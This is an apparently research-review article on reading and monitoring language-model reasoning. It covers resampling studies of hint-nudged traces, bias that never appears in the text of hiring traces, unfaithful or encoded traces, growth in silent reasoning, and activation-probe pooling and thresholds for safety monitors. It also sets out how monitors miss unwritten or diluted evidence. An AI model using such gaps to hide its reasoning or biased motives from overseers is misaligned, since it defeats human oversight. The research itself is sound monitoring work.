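A thought anchor is easiest to find when the answer changes at one point. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues studied a case where the answer doesn't change at a single point. They gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B each multiple-choice question 100 times with a hint toward a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", and 100 times without the hint. They then chose 40 questions for which the hint raised the share of runs that gave the hinted answer by more than ten percentage points. For each question, they picked a trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

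They then took the first sentence of the trace, placed it after the same question without the hint, and drew 100 rollouts. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. The prompt no longer contained the hint, so any remaining effect had to come from the transplanted sentences.

The share of hinted answers increased as more of the trace was transplanted, usually without a jump at any one sentence. Some increase was unavoidable, because the researchers had chosen traces that ended in the hinted answer, and the last few sentences would lead any reader to that answer. The increase is informative because it was gradual. Bigelow and colleagues' curves had long flat stretches and a few sharp steps, and the 66666 trace shifted at sentence 13, but here the change was spread over the whole trace.

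Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning. Throughout a trace, the model makes small choices about which fact to recall, how to present it and whether to reconsider, and the hint slightly biases many of them. The token "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had a hint. On this account, the reasoning is biased but still genuine, which fits other work in which hints failed to change the answer more than 80% of the time. A monitor may therefore find no single sentence that is a lie.

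An effect like this is very hard to detect one sentence at a time. Suppose each sentence in a 50-sentence trace raises the share of hinted answers by 1.4 percentage points, taking it from 10% to 80%. With 100 rollouts before and after a sentence, the standard error of the difference can be as high as seven points, so none of the 50 effects would stand out from the noise. It would take about 10,000 rollouts on each side of a sentence for 1.4 points to equal two standard errors.

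KL divergence makes the problem worse, because for small shifts it grows roughly with the square of the shift. A single jump from 10% to 80% has a divergence of 1.15. If the same change happens in 50 equal steps, the scores add up to only about 0.025, and a researcher who summed the importance of every sentence would conclude that almost nothing had happened. Differences in an answer's share do add up correctly, since 50 steps of 1.4 points make the full 70. They also show whether a sentence raised or lowered the share, which KL divergence does not.

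Macar and colleagues used differences of this kind to study how Qwen3-8B screens applicants for an IT job. They gave each of eight résumés four names that suggested different combinations of gender and ethnicity. For each version, they generated 500 traces and resampled only once from each sentence, which is far too few times to measure a sentence's effect in a single trace. They then grouped the sentences from each résumé's traces into 32 clusters with similar meanings and averaged the effects within each cluster. For one résumé, sentences saying that the question was only whether to interview the candidate raised the chance of a yes by 7.5 percentage points. For another, sentences mentioning that the candidate was bilingual lowered it by 5.9 points.

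Sentences that appeared more often for one group of names also tended to favour or harm the candidate in line with the model's known bias, although the correlation was only 0.25. The model almost never gives gender or ethnicity as a reason in its traces. The bias is visible only in how often the model raises each point across hundreds of traces, so the experiment can show which kinds of sentence contribute to the bias, but not whether the bias decided any one application.

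## What does the written text leave out at any unit?

In Macar and colleagues' hiring experiment, sentences about an applicant being bilingual lowered the chance of an interview for one résumé, but they didn't show why the model had brought the subject up. A sentence has a causal role if changing it changes what the model writes afterwards. It explains the result only if it is also faithful, which is researchers' term for text that accurately describes how the network produced the result. Resampling tests the causal role but gives little evidence about faithfulness. For example, the transplanted sentences in the hint experiment made the model more likely to give the hinted answer, but they didn't mention the hint.

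If the network did some computation without writing it down, that computation is missing from the trace whether we divide the trace into tokens, sentences or steps.

### Text as stored state

*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares a model to a person who is solving a problem on a whiteboard and whose memory resets every ten seconds. In each interval the person can read the board, think, and add one word. They would write down whatever helps them continue. They might do several sums in their head and write only the last result, or use abbreviations that mean nothing to anyone else.

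Each forward pass receives only the text so far, so that text is the state from which the process continues. It only has to support what comes next, not record what has already happened. Many different computations can produce the same state, and it can omit anything the network doesn't need or can work out again. Levy and colleagues add that each extra token slightly increases the network's computing capacity regardless of its content, so a passage may help partly through its length.

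The whiteboard picture is partly misleading because the network can also use its activations at earlier positions. It could recompute these from the text, but they can include results that the model never wrote. This would explain why restoring the original activations helped so much in the entropy study.

### One answer, several computations

Levy and colleagues illustrate the argument with the Catalan numbers, which appear in many counting problems and begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. If we number them from zero, the rule is

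$$C_n = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} C_i\, C_{n-1-i}$$

so $C_5$ = 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1 = 42. A program that writes each number and then reads the list to compute the next one needs all of the earlier numbers. Still, few people would accept "1, 1, 2, 5, 14" as an explanation of why the next number is 42.

The same list could come from a different rule, $C_n = C_{n-1} \times (4n-2)/(n+1)$, which gives 14 × 18/6 = 42 and uses only the latest number and its position. The text doesn't show which rule the program followed, but an intervention can distinguish them. If we change the written 2 to a 3, the first program outputs 47 and the second still outputs 42.

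| Written before the answer 42 | What the program does |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 | Multiplies pairs of earlier numbers and adds the products |
| 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 | Multiplies the latest number by a fraction |
| 1, 5 | Computes two numbers at a time and writes only the second |
| 11, 11, 12, 15, 24 | Adds 10 to every number it writes and subtracts it again when reading |

The last two programs are versions of examples from Levy and colleagues. One leaves out half of the intermediate results, and the other writes in a code that a reader would mistake for ordinary numbers. Levy and colleagues suggest that a sentence such as "I need to reconsider this approach" could also serve a purpose other than the one it describes.

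These examples show only what is possible. In language models, there is better evidence for omissions than for private codes. When von Recum and colleagues had a second model rewrite the trace so far, accuracy fell only a little. Rewriting would probably have destroyed a code that depended on exact wording, so the first model probably relied mostly on the text's ordinary meaning. This test can't rule out missing steps, though, because a paraphrase leaves out whatever the original left out.

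### Can readers tell what a step depends on?

People who read a trace usually form an idea of which steps led to which. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether these ideas match the effects of deleting sentences. They used traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B wrote on 15 grade-school maths problems. For a given target sentence, they deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model write the target again, always choosing the most probable token. Another language model rated the similarity of the new and old sentences from 0 to 10. The researchers counted a score of 2 or less as a change and 8 or more as no change, and left out the cases in between.

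They turned the results into 50 questions with four options each. Exactly one option was a sentence whose deletion changed the target, and participants also saw what the target would change into. The 80 participants were native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree, and the best scorers earned a bonus. They chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Experience with AI and level of education made no difference. When at least half of the participants chose the same option, it was right 42% of the time according to the paper's abstract and 40% according to its introduction.

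One question shows why the task is hard. James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct option is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model begins its next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find". A different earlier sentence in the trace looks like the obvious choice because it repeats the sprint length from the problem.

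This is a poor test of whether people understand the argument in a trace. Deleting the sentence about 60 metres has no effect partly because the question still contains that fact. Deleting the "Hmm" sentence changes what the model writes next, but the model may well state the length of the sprints a sentence later. Because the model always takes its most probable token, a small change in the probabilities can also produce a different sentence. The study does show that people can't predict the effect of a deletion by reading, and language models don't seem to be much better. In Wei and colleagues' comparison, models that ranked parts of a trace by reading them did clearly worse than methods that measured the effects.

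### When does a model have to write?

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and elsewhere, gives the main reason to expect that serious reasoning will remain visible in the text. In the standard design, information moves up from layer to layer and forward from earlier tokens to later ones, never back down. A result computed in layer 30 is available to layer 31 at every later token, but layer 5 can use it only if the model has written it down. The paper concludes that long chains of reasoning, in which each part depends on the one before, must pass through the text.

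In the 48-layer model that Bogdan and colleagues studied, a chain of dependent computations that bypasses the written text can be at most 48 layers long, however many tokens the trace contains. If the chain passes through every written token, it can be about 200,000 layers long in a trace of 4,208 tokens. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* turns the limit on chains that bypass the text into a measure that developers could report. The measure follows a definition by Google DeepMind researchers and is the length of the longest computational path that doesn't pass through anything readable.

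This limit applies only to steps that depend on one another. The network can do many operations in parallel, such as looking up the binary form of all five digits of 66666 at once. Forty-eight layers may be enough for an easy problem, in which case the model doesn't need to write out its steps.

*CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* makes a related point, using a distinction from earlier work by Emmons and colleagues. A trace may only justify the answer after the fact if the model could have answered without it, but it is part of the computation when the task is too hard to solve silently. Following a simple hint takes no reasoning, so concealing one doesn't show that a model could conceal its working on a hard problem. The same reservation applies to the reading test, because the models solved all its maths problems and may hardly have needed their traces.

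### How much can models solve without writing?

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reports tests that AISI carries out on frontier models before release. The researchers had models answer maths problems without writing any working, and rated each problem's difficulty by how long a strong competition student would need. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student an estimated 40 minutes. The best model tested earlier had reached an estimated 6 minutes.

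The time a person takes to solve a problem is a convenient scale, but it doesn't measure the length of a chain of reasoning. A student may spend most of the 40 minutes looking for an approach that a network might recognise immediately from similar problems, and the remaining steps could be few. Memory may also matter. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (CoT stands for chain of thought) acknowledges that some of its questions test recall of facts, though Redwood expects the main result to reflect reasoning fairly well.

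Redwood Research estimated time horizons, which are how long humans take to complete tasks that a model gets right half the time. Without written reasoning, the horizon has doubled about once a year. Earlier researchers found that it doubled every 182 days on software tasks with written reasoning. The two trends separated after GPT-4, and Redwood Research attributes most of the progress since then to reasoning in text. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ.

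GPT-6 Astra's result doesn't fit this slow trend well. AISI's figure rose from 6 minutes for the best model it had tested before to 40 minutes for Astra. That is about 2.7 doublings, which would take roughly 2.7 years at the slower rate. The two organisations used different problems, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but it would still be unwise to rely on the slower trend to predict what the next models can do silently.

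### What makes silent reasoning stronger?

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) compared the effects of several aspects of a model's development, including its initial training on text, its architecture and its later reinforcement learning. Performance without a reasoning trace improved with some changes to the architecture and with lower perplexity in the base model, which is the model before any training to reason.

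Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For $T$ tokens it is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(z_t \mid z_{<t})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 4 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among four tokens. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) attributes most of what current models can do to training better predictors, and proposes that developers compare their progress by perplexity.

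If that is right, developers can't easily avoid the growth of unwritten reasoning, because it comes from the same improvement that makes models better in general. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence that base-model perplexity is strongly correlated with the ability to reason silently, and asks leading companies to publish the relationship for their own models. Larger networks and longer training lower perplexity, but they could also improve silent reasoning in other ways, so lower perplexity may accompany better silent reasoning more than it causes it.

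Architecture has a more direct effect. A looped transformer sends its activations through the same layers several times before it writes a token. If the 48-layer model did this four times, its longest unwritten chain would grow from 48 layers to 192. draganover cites a press report that GPT-6 Astra has such a design. This could explain some of Astra's lead in AISI's test, though the test can't separate the effect of looping from that of better initial training.

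### How much can a reader still rely on?

The argument from serial depth and the argument from Levy and colleagues are compatible. A program that can compute only one Catalan number per cycle has to write intermediate results, but it can still leave out the rule for computing them. Hard tasks force a model to put something useful in the text without forcing it to describe the computation between one token and the next.

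The intermediate results are enough for many purposes. *Monitoring monitorability* argues that establishing faithfulness is usually unnecessary, because overseers mainly want to identify particular things about a model's behaviour, such as whether it will cause harm. Similarly, someone can see from the list whether the Catalan program has reached 14 without knowing the formula. This argument is convincing for plans that take many dependent steps, but much weaker for a motive or a bias, which may need only a small part of one forward pass. The hiring model, for example, could respond to a name without writing that it was doing so.

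The absence of something from a trace is informative only if the model couldn't have done it silently. What a model can do silently varies by model, and AISI's figures suggest that the range of tasks that require written reasoning is shrinking. A 40-minute competition problem is still much smaller than a project that takes people weeks, and an agent on such a project has to keep its intermediate results somewhere. But if the decisions that matter most to an overseer are each simple, the agent could make them without writing them down.

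Developers may be able to influence how well traces can be monitored. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe a training stage that rewards traces for having high mutual information with the model's output, meaning that knowing the trace greatly reduces uncertainty about the output. They tried it on three models whose traces had become harder to monitor, in one case because of compression, and monitoring improved in all three. But high mutual information doesn't guarantee a readable explanation. If a trace adds 10 to each Catalan number and lists 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, someone who knows the code learns exactly as much about the answer as they would from the ordinary numbers.

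### Reading the activations of a whole step

Work that never reaches the text may still be visible in the activations. Researchers who want to know what a model did over a sentence or a reasoning step can average the activations of its $N$ tokens at one layer and analyse the result:

$$\bar{h} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} h_t$$

One tool for this is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to describe activations using a dictionary of features like a transcoder's. It turns $\bar{h}$ into a list of feature strengths $f$ and then tries to rebuild the original from the list. If the rebuilt version is $\hat{h}$, training typically minimises

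$$\lVert \bar{h} - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |f_j|$$

A sparse autoencoder's training loss has one term that penalises errors in reconstructing the input and another that keeps most features at zero. A researcher then collects the steps in which one feature is strongest and identifies what they share, such as checking an earlier result. Unlike a probe, which needs labelled examples of the property it detects, a sparse autoencoder can find activities that nobody thought to label.

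Averaging should work best for properties that last for a whole step. The kind of reasoning is a good candidate, because Jeong and colleagues found that its signal was evenly spread in the middle layers.

Averaging over a step can easily hide brief events. Suppose one feature has a strength of 3 at one token in a 30-token step and zero elsewhere, while another has a strength of 0.5 throughout. Their averages are 0.1 and 0.5, so an autoencoder limited to a few active features may drop the first. But the brief event could be the interesting one, such as when the model registers that 66666 has a leading zero before writing anything about it. An alternative is to take a reading at every token and combine the readings afterwards.

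The average also depends on how the trace is segmented. If a step contains a calculation and a check, $\bar{h}$ mixes the two, and a feature found in it may describe neither. With a different rule for cutting the trace, the autoencoder would train on different averages and could learn different features. As with a probe, researchers have to change a feature to find out whether the model uses it.

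Success on familiar examples also doesn't guarantee much. *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks* compares methods for interpreting reasoning traces, mostly on tasks that require a yes-or-no judgement. Each method's score is the share of positive cases it gets right times the share of negative cases it gets right, so a method that gets 80% of positives and 70% of negatives right scores 0.56, and one that always answers yes scores zero. The researchers tune each method's decision threshold on one set of examples, then keep it fixed when they test the method on examples of a different kind. On some of the tasks, none of the methods they tried worked.

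## How are many small readings combined into one verdict?

A probe that reads a 10,000-token message produces 10,000 scores, but its user needs one decision, such as whether to block the message. Combining the scores into a single number is called pooling. Choosing a pooling rule is also choosing a unit, even when the probe takes every reading at a token. If the rule takes the highest score, a message counts as harmful when any one token looks harmful, whereas if it takes the average, the message has to look harmful on the whole.

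Pooling across token positions can recover information that no single position retains. The last token's activations can draw on everything before it, but *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains that each position keeps only a compressed and filtered version of the earlier text. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), reading the last token worked best for detecting environmental content, while taking the maximum over all tokens worked best for social and governance content.

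### Four pooling rules

Let $s_t$ be the probe's score at token $t$ in a text of $N$ tokens, and $h_t$ the activations there.

| Rule | Pooled score | Signal it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_t s_t$ | Evidence spread over most of the text |
| Maximum | $\max_t s_t$ | A single revealing token |
| Largest rolling mean | $\max_t \frac{1}{w}\sum_{k=0}^{w-1} s_{t-k}$ | A passage of about $w$ tokens or more |
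| Attention | $\sum_t \alpha_t s_t$, where $\alpha_t = e^{q \cdot h_t} / \sum_j e^{q \cdot h_j}$ | Evidence in several places that training can teach the probe to find |

In attention pooling, $q$ is a vector the probe learns, and the weights $\alpha_t$ add up to 1. A related rule, softmax pooling, computes the weights from the scores, so higher scores count for more.

Suppose 20 tokens in a 10,000-token message score 0.9 and the other 9,980 score 0.05. The mean is (20 × 0.9 + 9,980 × 0.05) / 10,000 = 0.052. A harmless message that scores 0.05 throughout has a mean of 0.050, and variation between harmless messages would easily hide the difference. The next table compares the four rules. For the rolling mean, we use a ten-token window, and for attention, we assume that each of the 20 tokens gets 400 times the weight of an ordinary token.

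| Rule | The 20 tokens are consecutive | The 20 tokens are far apart |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.052 | 0.052 |
| Maximum | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Largest rolling mean | 0.90 | 0.135 |
| Attention | 0.43 | 0.43 |

If the message grows to a million tokens and still contains only 20 suspicious ones, the attention score falls to 0.057. Attention pooling is still an average, so enough ordinary text eventually outweighs the suspicious tokens. To prevent this, the extra weight on the 20 tokens would have to grow in proportion to the message's length.

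The maximum has the opposite problem. If one harmless token in 100,000 scores 0.9 by chance, a message of 1,000 tokens has a 1% chance of containing one, while a message of a million tokens contains about ten. The rolling mean protects against isolated spikes, but its window has to match the length of the signal. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) counted 13,277 passages of unsupported claims in a standard dataset, with a median length of five tokens. If five tokens score 0.9, the highest rolling mean is 0.475 with a ten-token window but only 0.156 with a 40-token window.

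### Pooling on million-token prompts

The best evidence on long inputs comes from Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Their probes use the activations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and a few conversations, and chose every threshold on short prompts. They then tested the probes on requests surrounded by whole code repositories, where the harmless prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens.

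| Pooling rule | Attacks missed, short prompts | Attacks missed, long prompts | False alarms, short prompts | False alarms, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Attention in training, maximum in use | 8.4% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 44.0% |
| Largest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 13.6% |
| MultiMax with 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 82.1% |
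| Largest rolling attention mean | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Attention, with long prompts in training | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |

The moving average gives recent tokens more weight. MultiMax learns several scores, called heads, takes the maximum of each and adds up the maxima. The largest rolling attention mean applies attention pooling inside each ten-token window and takes the highest result.

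On short prompts, all seven probes have similar error rates, so a developer who tested only short prompts would have little reason to prefer one. On long prompts, the rules that average over the whole text miss nearly every attack, and most of the rules that take a maximum raise many false alarms. The paper at one point describes attention pooling as prone to false alarms on long inputs, but in its results the problem is missed attacks.

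The mean probe is also simpler than the others in ways besides pooling, so its poor result isn't entirely due to pooling. Comparing the second and sixth rows is fairer because those probes process each token in much the same way before pooling. Restricting attention to a short window cut the missed attacks from 87.9% to 3.0%. This advantage doesn't depend on the exact threshold. When Kramár and colleagues chose new thresholds, giving missed attacks a fifth of their original weight, the windowed probe missed 10.0% of the long attacks and the ordinary attention probe missed 92.2%.

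Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The windowed rule missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation, while the moving average missed 5%. However, the moving average also flagged 75% of harmless conversations about security.

### When the evidence is spread out

On other tasks, averaging works better. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compares six pooling rules for probes trained on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. On test datasets quite unlike the training data, attention, softmax and mean pooling did best overall, and reading only the last token did consistently badly. Taking the maximum or the largest rolling mean did nearly as well as the best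 rules on one set of medical dialogues, perhaps because particular words there revealed the answer.

McKenzie and colleagues explain that whether a situation is serious often depends on the whole conversation. But they found that a request for help with harassing people scored lower when it followed a request for a holiday itinerary, which is a small-scale example of the dilution problem. Their best probe caught 43% of the serious cases at a false-alarm rate of 1%, so even with good pooling it wasn't accurate enough to use on its own.

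The maximum did better than the mean at detecting factual errors in long answers. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) tested three models at two length limits, and maximum pooling had the highest average AUROC in all six conditions. For Mistral-Nemo, the maximum's lead over the mean increased from 8.1 to 12.1 points when the average answer grew from 237 to 922 tokens. Dilution would produce this pattern, though the longer answers also contained a different share of errors.

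The windowed rule from the Gemini study doesn't always perform best either. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, compared it with other rules on conversations about chemical weapons, using a version of AUROC that emphasises low false-alarm rates. On Llama-3.1-8B, the windowed rule scored 70.1%, compared with 78.9% for an earlier method that smooths scores over 16 tokens and 81.0% for their own rule.

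The rule from He et al. averages the scores of the eight highest-scoring 16-token windows. It is meant to stop a single technical term from triggering an alarm by requiring several windows to support the verdict. But the formula lets the windows overlap. Each token belongs to up to 16 windows, so a spike at one token can raise all eight scores. The rule may therefore act much like a slightly longer window, and requiring windows that don't overlap would test the idea better. On Llama, the gain over the earlier method was smaller than the variation between training runs, although the other two models also showed gains.

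In the legal study by JeaniceK and colleagues, attention pooling was 95% accurate at predicting which verdict the model was leaning toward after each sentence, compared with 72% for the mean. MultiMax and the moving average scored 33% and 24%, worse than guessing, which suggests that training failed. The project used default settings, so these figures are weak evidence about maximum-based rules in general. But such rules are a poor match for this task because they pick out the strongest evidence of one thing, while the model can lean toward either verdict.

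### Labels for tokens and labels for whole exchanges

Pooling also matters during training, because labels often describe larger units than those the probe reads. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless chemistry question, and only one goes on to something dangerous. If every token gets its conversation's label, the shared opening is labeled harmful in one conversation and harmless in the other. A probe trained equally on all tokens learns to give the opening a 50% chance of being harmful, even though it is harmless.

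Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe this problem and a solution that Anthropic built into its safeguards. They average the raw scores over 16 tokens, writing $\bar{z}_t$ for the result, and weight the training error at each token by

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\bar{z}_j/\tau}}$$

With $\tau = 1$, the value they used, a token with a smoothed score of 3 has about 400 times the weight of one with a score of −3. Training therefore penalizes the probe very little for calling the opening harmless, but heavily for a confident alarm anywhere in a harmless conversation. Smoothing and weighting each lowered the share of attacks that got through, and using both lowered it most. The final probe, on Claude Sonnet 4, let through about 1.4% of attacks in a collection of around 7,000, with its threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations.

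Labelling smaller pieces of text reduces the mismatch but doesn't remove it. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) labels names, dates and similar items. In "born in 2002", only the last digits may be wrong, so labelling every token as an error would train the probe on some false labels. Training therefore starts by comparing every token's score with the label and gradually shifts to comparing only the highest score in each item. The verdict then applies to the whole item, and the probe can learn which token signals an error without anyone marking it.

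### From agent steps to a run

An agent's run needs two stages of pooling, first from tokens to steps and then from steps to the episode. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) uses only the tokens of each step's action or message and leaves out the reasoning before it. It then compares the mean, minimum, first and last of the steps' confidence scores. The minimum corresponds to the maximum in the table of rules, because low confidence is the warning sign. Groups of agents need a further stage. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) scores each message at its last token and combines the scores across rounds and agents into one risk value for the group.

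*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) tested two ways of summarizing the scores across reasoning traces that contained an error, using either the highest score or the share of steps above a threshold. In every model, both measures failed to separate the traces that recovered from those that did not. The researchers had predicted in advance that the share of steps would work better, which seems natural because a brief spike should matter less than scores that stay high. Another option is to keep the whole curve of scores and train a second classifier on its shape, as *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) does.

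### How false alarms accumulate

The simplest rule is to raise an alarm for a run if the reading at any step crosses a threshold. If 1% of harmless steps cross it by mistake, and the mistakes are independent, a harmless run of 200 steps avoids an alarm with probability 0.99<sup>200</sup> = 0.13, so the monitor interrupts about 87% of such runs.

Mistakes at nearby steps are rarely independent, because the same unusual file or topic stays in the text the model reads. If a run's steps always triggered the alarm together or not at all, only 1% of harmless runs would be interrupted. Most cases fall between this and independence. For example, if runs still average two false flags but the flags come in bursts of ten, there are 0.2 bursts per run and about 18% of runs contain one. If false flags were spread out more evenly than chance, more runs would have one than under independence, possibly nearly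 all of them.

The dataset of unsupported claims shows how strong clustering in text can be. A token was part of such a claim with probability 0.902 if the previous token was, and 0.006 if it wasn't. These figures describe the claims, not a detector's mistakes, but they make it unsafe to assume that neighbouring readings are independent.

### Setting the threshold on whole runs

A researcher can set the threshold using complete runs, without estimating how the steps depend on one another. The researcher collects harmless runs, records the most suspicious score in each, and chooses a threshold that few of these scores exceed. Each recorded score already reflects the dependence between steps in that run. In *E-valuator*, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) prove that this works for agent runs even when their length is not known in advance.

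Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, use a similar method. If a threshold flags $k$ of $n$ harmless runs, it is acceptable when

$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the false-alarm rate they are willing to accept on average. With 99 harmless runs and a limit of 5%, the threshold may flag four of them.

Another option is to divide the allowed rate by the number of steps. *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) considers both approaches for image generators. Dividing also guarantees the overall rate, but a limit of 1% over 200 steps allows only 0.005% at each step. By the same formula, setting a separate threshold for each step would take at least 19,999 harmless runs, compared with 99 using each run's highest score. Sadhuka and colleagues also offer a stronger guarantee, which holds for all but a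 small share of possible calibration sets. Being 95% sure of a rate no higher than 1% would take at least 299 harmless runs.

Schirmer and colleagues tested their rule on maths solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-7B, with another model scoring each step. The false-alarm rate stayed within the chosen limit, and the monitor flagged wrong solutions about halfway through on average. But even with a correct threshold, the monitor misses many wrong solutions if the step scores are weak. With a 30% limit on false alarms for Mistral, it caught over 90% of wrong solutions. When the researchers replaced the scores with the lowest token probability in each step, which takes very little computation, it caught only about 50%.

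The two studies differ on whether a more elaborate rule is worthwhile. Sadhuka and colleagues combine all the scores so far into an estimate of how much better those scores fit failing runs than successful ones, and report that this stops failing runs earlier than a threshold on the raw scores. Schirmer and colleagues found that the simple threshold raised the alarm earlier. However, their measure of delay covers only the failures that each method caught, so a method that also catches difficult cases near the end of a run will look slower, even if it is just as fast on the easy ones.

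### Do thresholds set on short inputs hold on long ones?

All these guarantees assume that new runs resemble the ones used to set the threshold. Suppose a threshold on the highest score gives false alarms in 1% of harmless 20-step runs. If mistakes at different steps are independent, the same threshold gives false alarms in 9.6% of harmless 200-step runs.

The false-alarm rate of the 20-head MultiMax probe rose from 1.1% on short prompts to 82.1% on long ones. If mistakes were independent, making the prompts about 150 times longer would be enough to cause this. The long harmless prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens, so length alone could explain the rise if the short ones averaged around 6,000. But the added repositories also changed the content, and MultiMax results varied a lot between training runs. Another MultiMax probe had a false-alarm rate of only 7.8% on the long prompts.

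A developer could set separate thresholds for different run lengths, but this requires enough long harmless runs, and a run's final length isn't known while it is being monitored. The developer could instead divide a fixed allowance of false alarms across the run, for example half for the first 100 steps, a quarter for the next 100, and so on. The total then stays within the limit at any length, but the monitor becomes less sensitive as the run goes on, so it is more likely to miss late misbehavior. Schirmer and colleagues suggest thresholds that vary by step as future work, since scores may change systematically over a run.

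Better thresholds won't help if long harmless texts look suspicious throughout. He et al. report that their probe still performs poorly on long professional conversations full of technical terms, where the evidence seems consistent from one passage to the next.

Even a very low false-alarm rate per exchange can be too high when the unit is an agent's whole run. Anthropic's system uses a probe as a first filter and sends suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. In a month of tests on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the complete system flagged 0.05%. If most of those flags were mistakes, the mistakes were independent, and a run consisted of 200 such exchanges, the system would interrupt about 9.5% of harmless runs.

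## Can a fault be pinned to a single step?

When an answer is wrong or an agent's run fails, developers want to know which step to fix. They can also use this information in training. In process supervision, a model gets feedback on each step of a solution, while in outcome supervision it gets feedback only on the final answer. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues (2023) had people label the steps of mathematical solutions as right or wrong. A model trained on these labels picked out correct solutions more reliably than one trained on outcomes.

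A label of this kind records whether a step is sound, which doesn't establish whether the step caused the failure.

### The first false step and the step responsible

In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) gave their annotators an example in which the first false step differs from the step most responsible for the answer. A physics problem states that a body starts at height R, but step 2 of the solution puts it at 2R, and the solution uses 2R from then on. Step 7 makes a separate mistake about a relative displacement, and this mistake determines the numerical answer.

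Their annotators had to mark step 2. A reader can find the first false step just by checking each claim in order, but finding the step most responsible also requires judging what would have happened otherwise. The first false step can be harmless. In the invented trace about 66666, the first false step is the sentence that gives 20, and the trace still ends in the right answer.

### 237 physics solutions

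Yeadon and colleagues took 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, and had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solve them in numbered steps, so the models set the step boundaries themselves. Physicists labelled 174 of the 237 solutions, and two language models debated the labels for all 237. The lead author settled the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. Of the solutions, 130 were sound, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 reached the right answer despite an error in the reasoning.

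In a pilot, six annotators labelled 18 solutions. The rate of agreement between pairs of annotators was 0.930 on whether the answer was correct, 0.859 on whether the solution contained an error, and only 0.434 on the exact step of the error. Allowing a difference of one step raised the last figure to 0.643. The annotators disagreed most about how to treat exploratory reasoning, such as an approach the model tries and then drops.

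Eight language models, ranging from the comparatively weak Qwen3-32B to Anthropic's Fable 5, then served as monitors. Each looked for the first false step under several conditions. The table gives averages over the monitors. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty solutions that a monitor flags and the share of sound solutions that it passes, so guessing scores 0.5.

| What the monitor sees | Balanced accuracy | Share of faulty solutions with the exact step named |
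|---|---|---|
| One step at a time, with later steps hidden | 0.614 | 0.196 |
| The whole solution | 0.637 | 0.261 |
| The whole solution and an unverified answer | 0.712 | 0.291 |
| The whole solution and an answer marked as correct | 0.796 | 0.379 |
| Its own first verdict, then the correct answer | 0.783 | 0.418 |

Individual monitors varied widely around these averages. When reading whole solutions without an answer, Fable 5 had a balanced accuracy of 0.844, while the weakest monitor scored 0.525.

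### Is it worse to read step by step?

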